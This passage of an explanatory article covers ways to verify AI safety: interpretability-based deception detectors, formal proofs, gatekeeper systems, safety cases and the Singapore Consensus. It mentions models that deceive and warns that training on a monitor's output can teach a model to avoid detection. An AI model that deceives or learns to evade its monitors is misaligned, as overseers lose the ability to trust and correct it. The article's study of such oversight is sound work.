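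The detector's error rates are hard to determine. Researchers can train models to deceive and measure how many the detector catches, but deception that arises without such training may look different inside the model. Casper and Mindermann also warn that using a monitor's output as a training signal can make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of the behaviour. They note that some developers already use interpretability to supplement their evaluations, but say it is unclear how much it adds to simpler methods.

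A proof that a model does not deceive would be much stronger than other evidence, but it would require a definition of deception in terms of the network's numbers, which nobody has. Interpretability-based proofs have also worked only on tiny networks so far. Neither kind of guarantee therefore covers people who take advice from a large model without a gatekeeper, and they must rely on weaker evidence.

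### Portfolios and the word "guaranteed"

Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both favour a portfolio of safety methods. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann called hers an "anytime" portfolio, meaning that developers should use the best methods available whenever dangerous systems arrive. They would have to rely on evaluations if that happened within a year, but more ambitious methods might be ready if it took three to five years. She would also add evaluations, interpretability and anomaly detection to a gatekeeper.

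Casper and Mindermann were among the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI, sat on its steering committee. The Singapore Consensus treats red-teaming, quantitative verification and the study of models' internals and behaviour as complementary kinds of evidence. It concludes that current verification methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though verification may eventually do so for some AI systems.

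It also suggests a way to check actions against requirements that nobody can state exactly. A separate AI system with no goals of its own would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, and block the action if that probability was too high. This would cover far more uses than a formal rule, but the guarantee would depend on a proven limit on the system's errors.

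Developers could combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. For an agent in a hospital, a proof might show that it reads only the files in one folder, while tests and interpretability support the claim that it doesn't mislead doctors. Suppose the proof and its assumptions leave a one in a billion chance of a serious failure each year, and the other evidence leaves a one in a thousand chance. The limit on the total risk is then about one in a thousand, and improving the proof would hardly lower it.

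The language used about these guarantees has already become less confident. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The 2026 edition omits that sentence from the corresponding section. Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise 100 per cent safety. A researcher who works on the approach has gone further, calling the name a misnomer if the method is one imperfect layer among several. Others argue that a single layer can carry a guarantee even if the full set of safety measures does not.

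That distinction is sound, but the name "guaranteed safe AI" obscures it, because "guaranteed" describes a property that holds under stated assumptions, while "safe AI" sounds like a description of the whole system. The hospital's supplier could honestly guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the agent will read only the files in its folder, but it could not honestly sell the agent as guaranteed safe.
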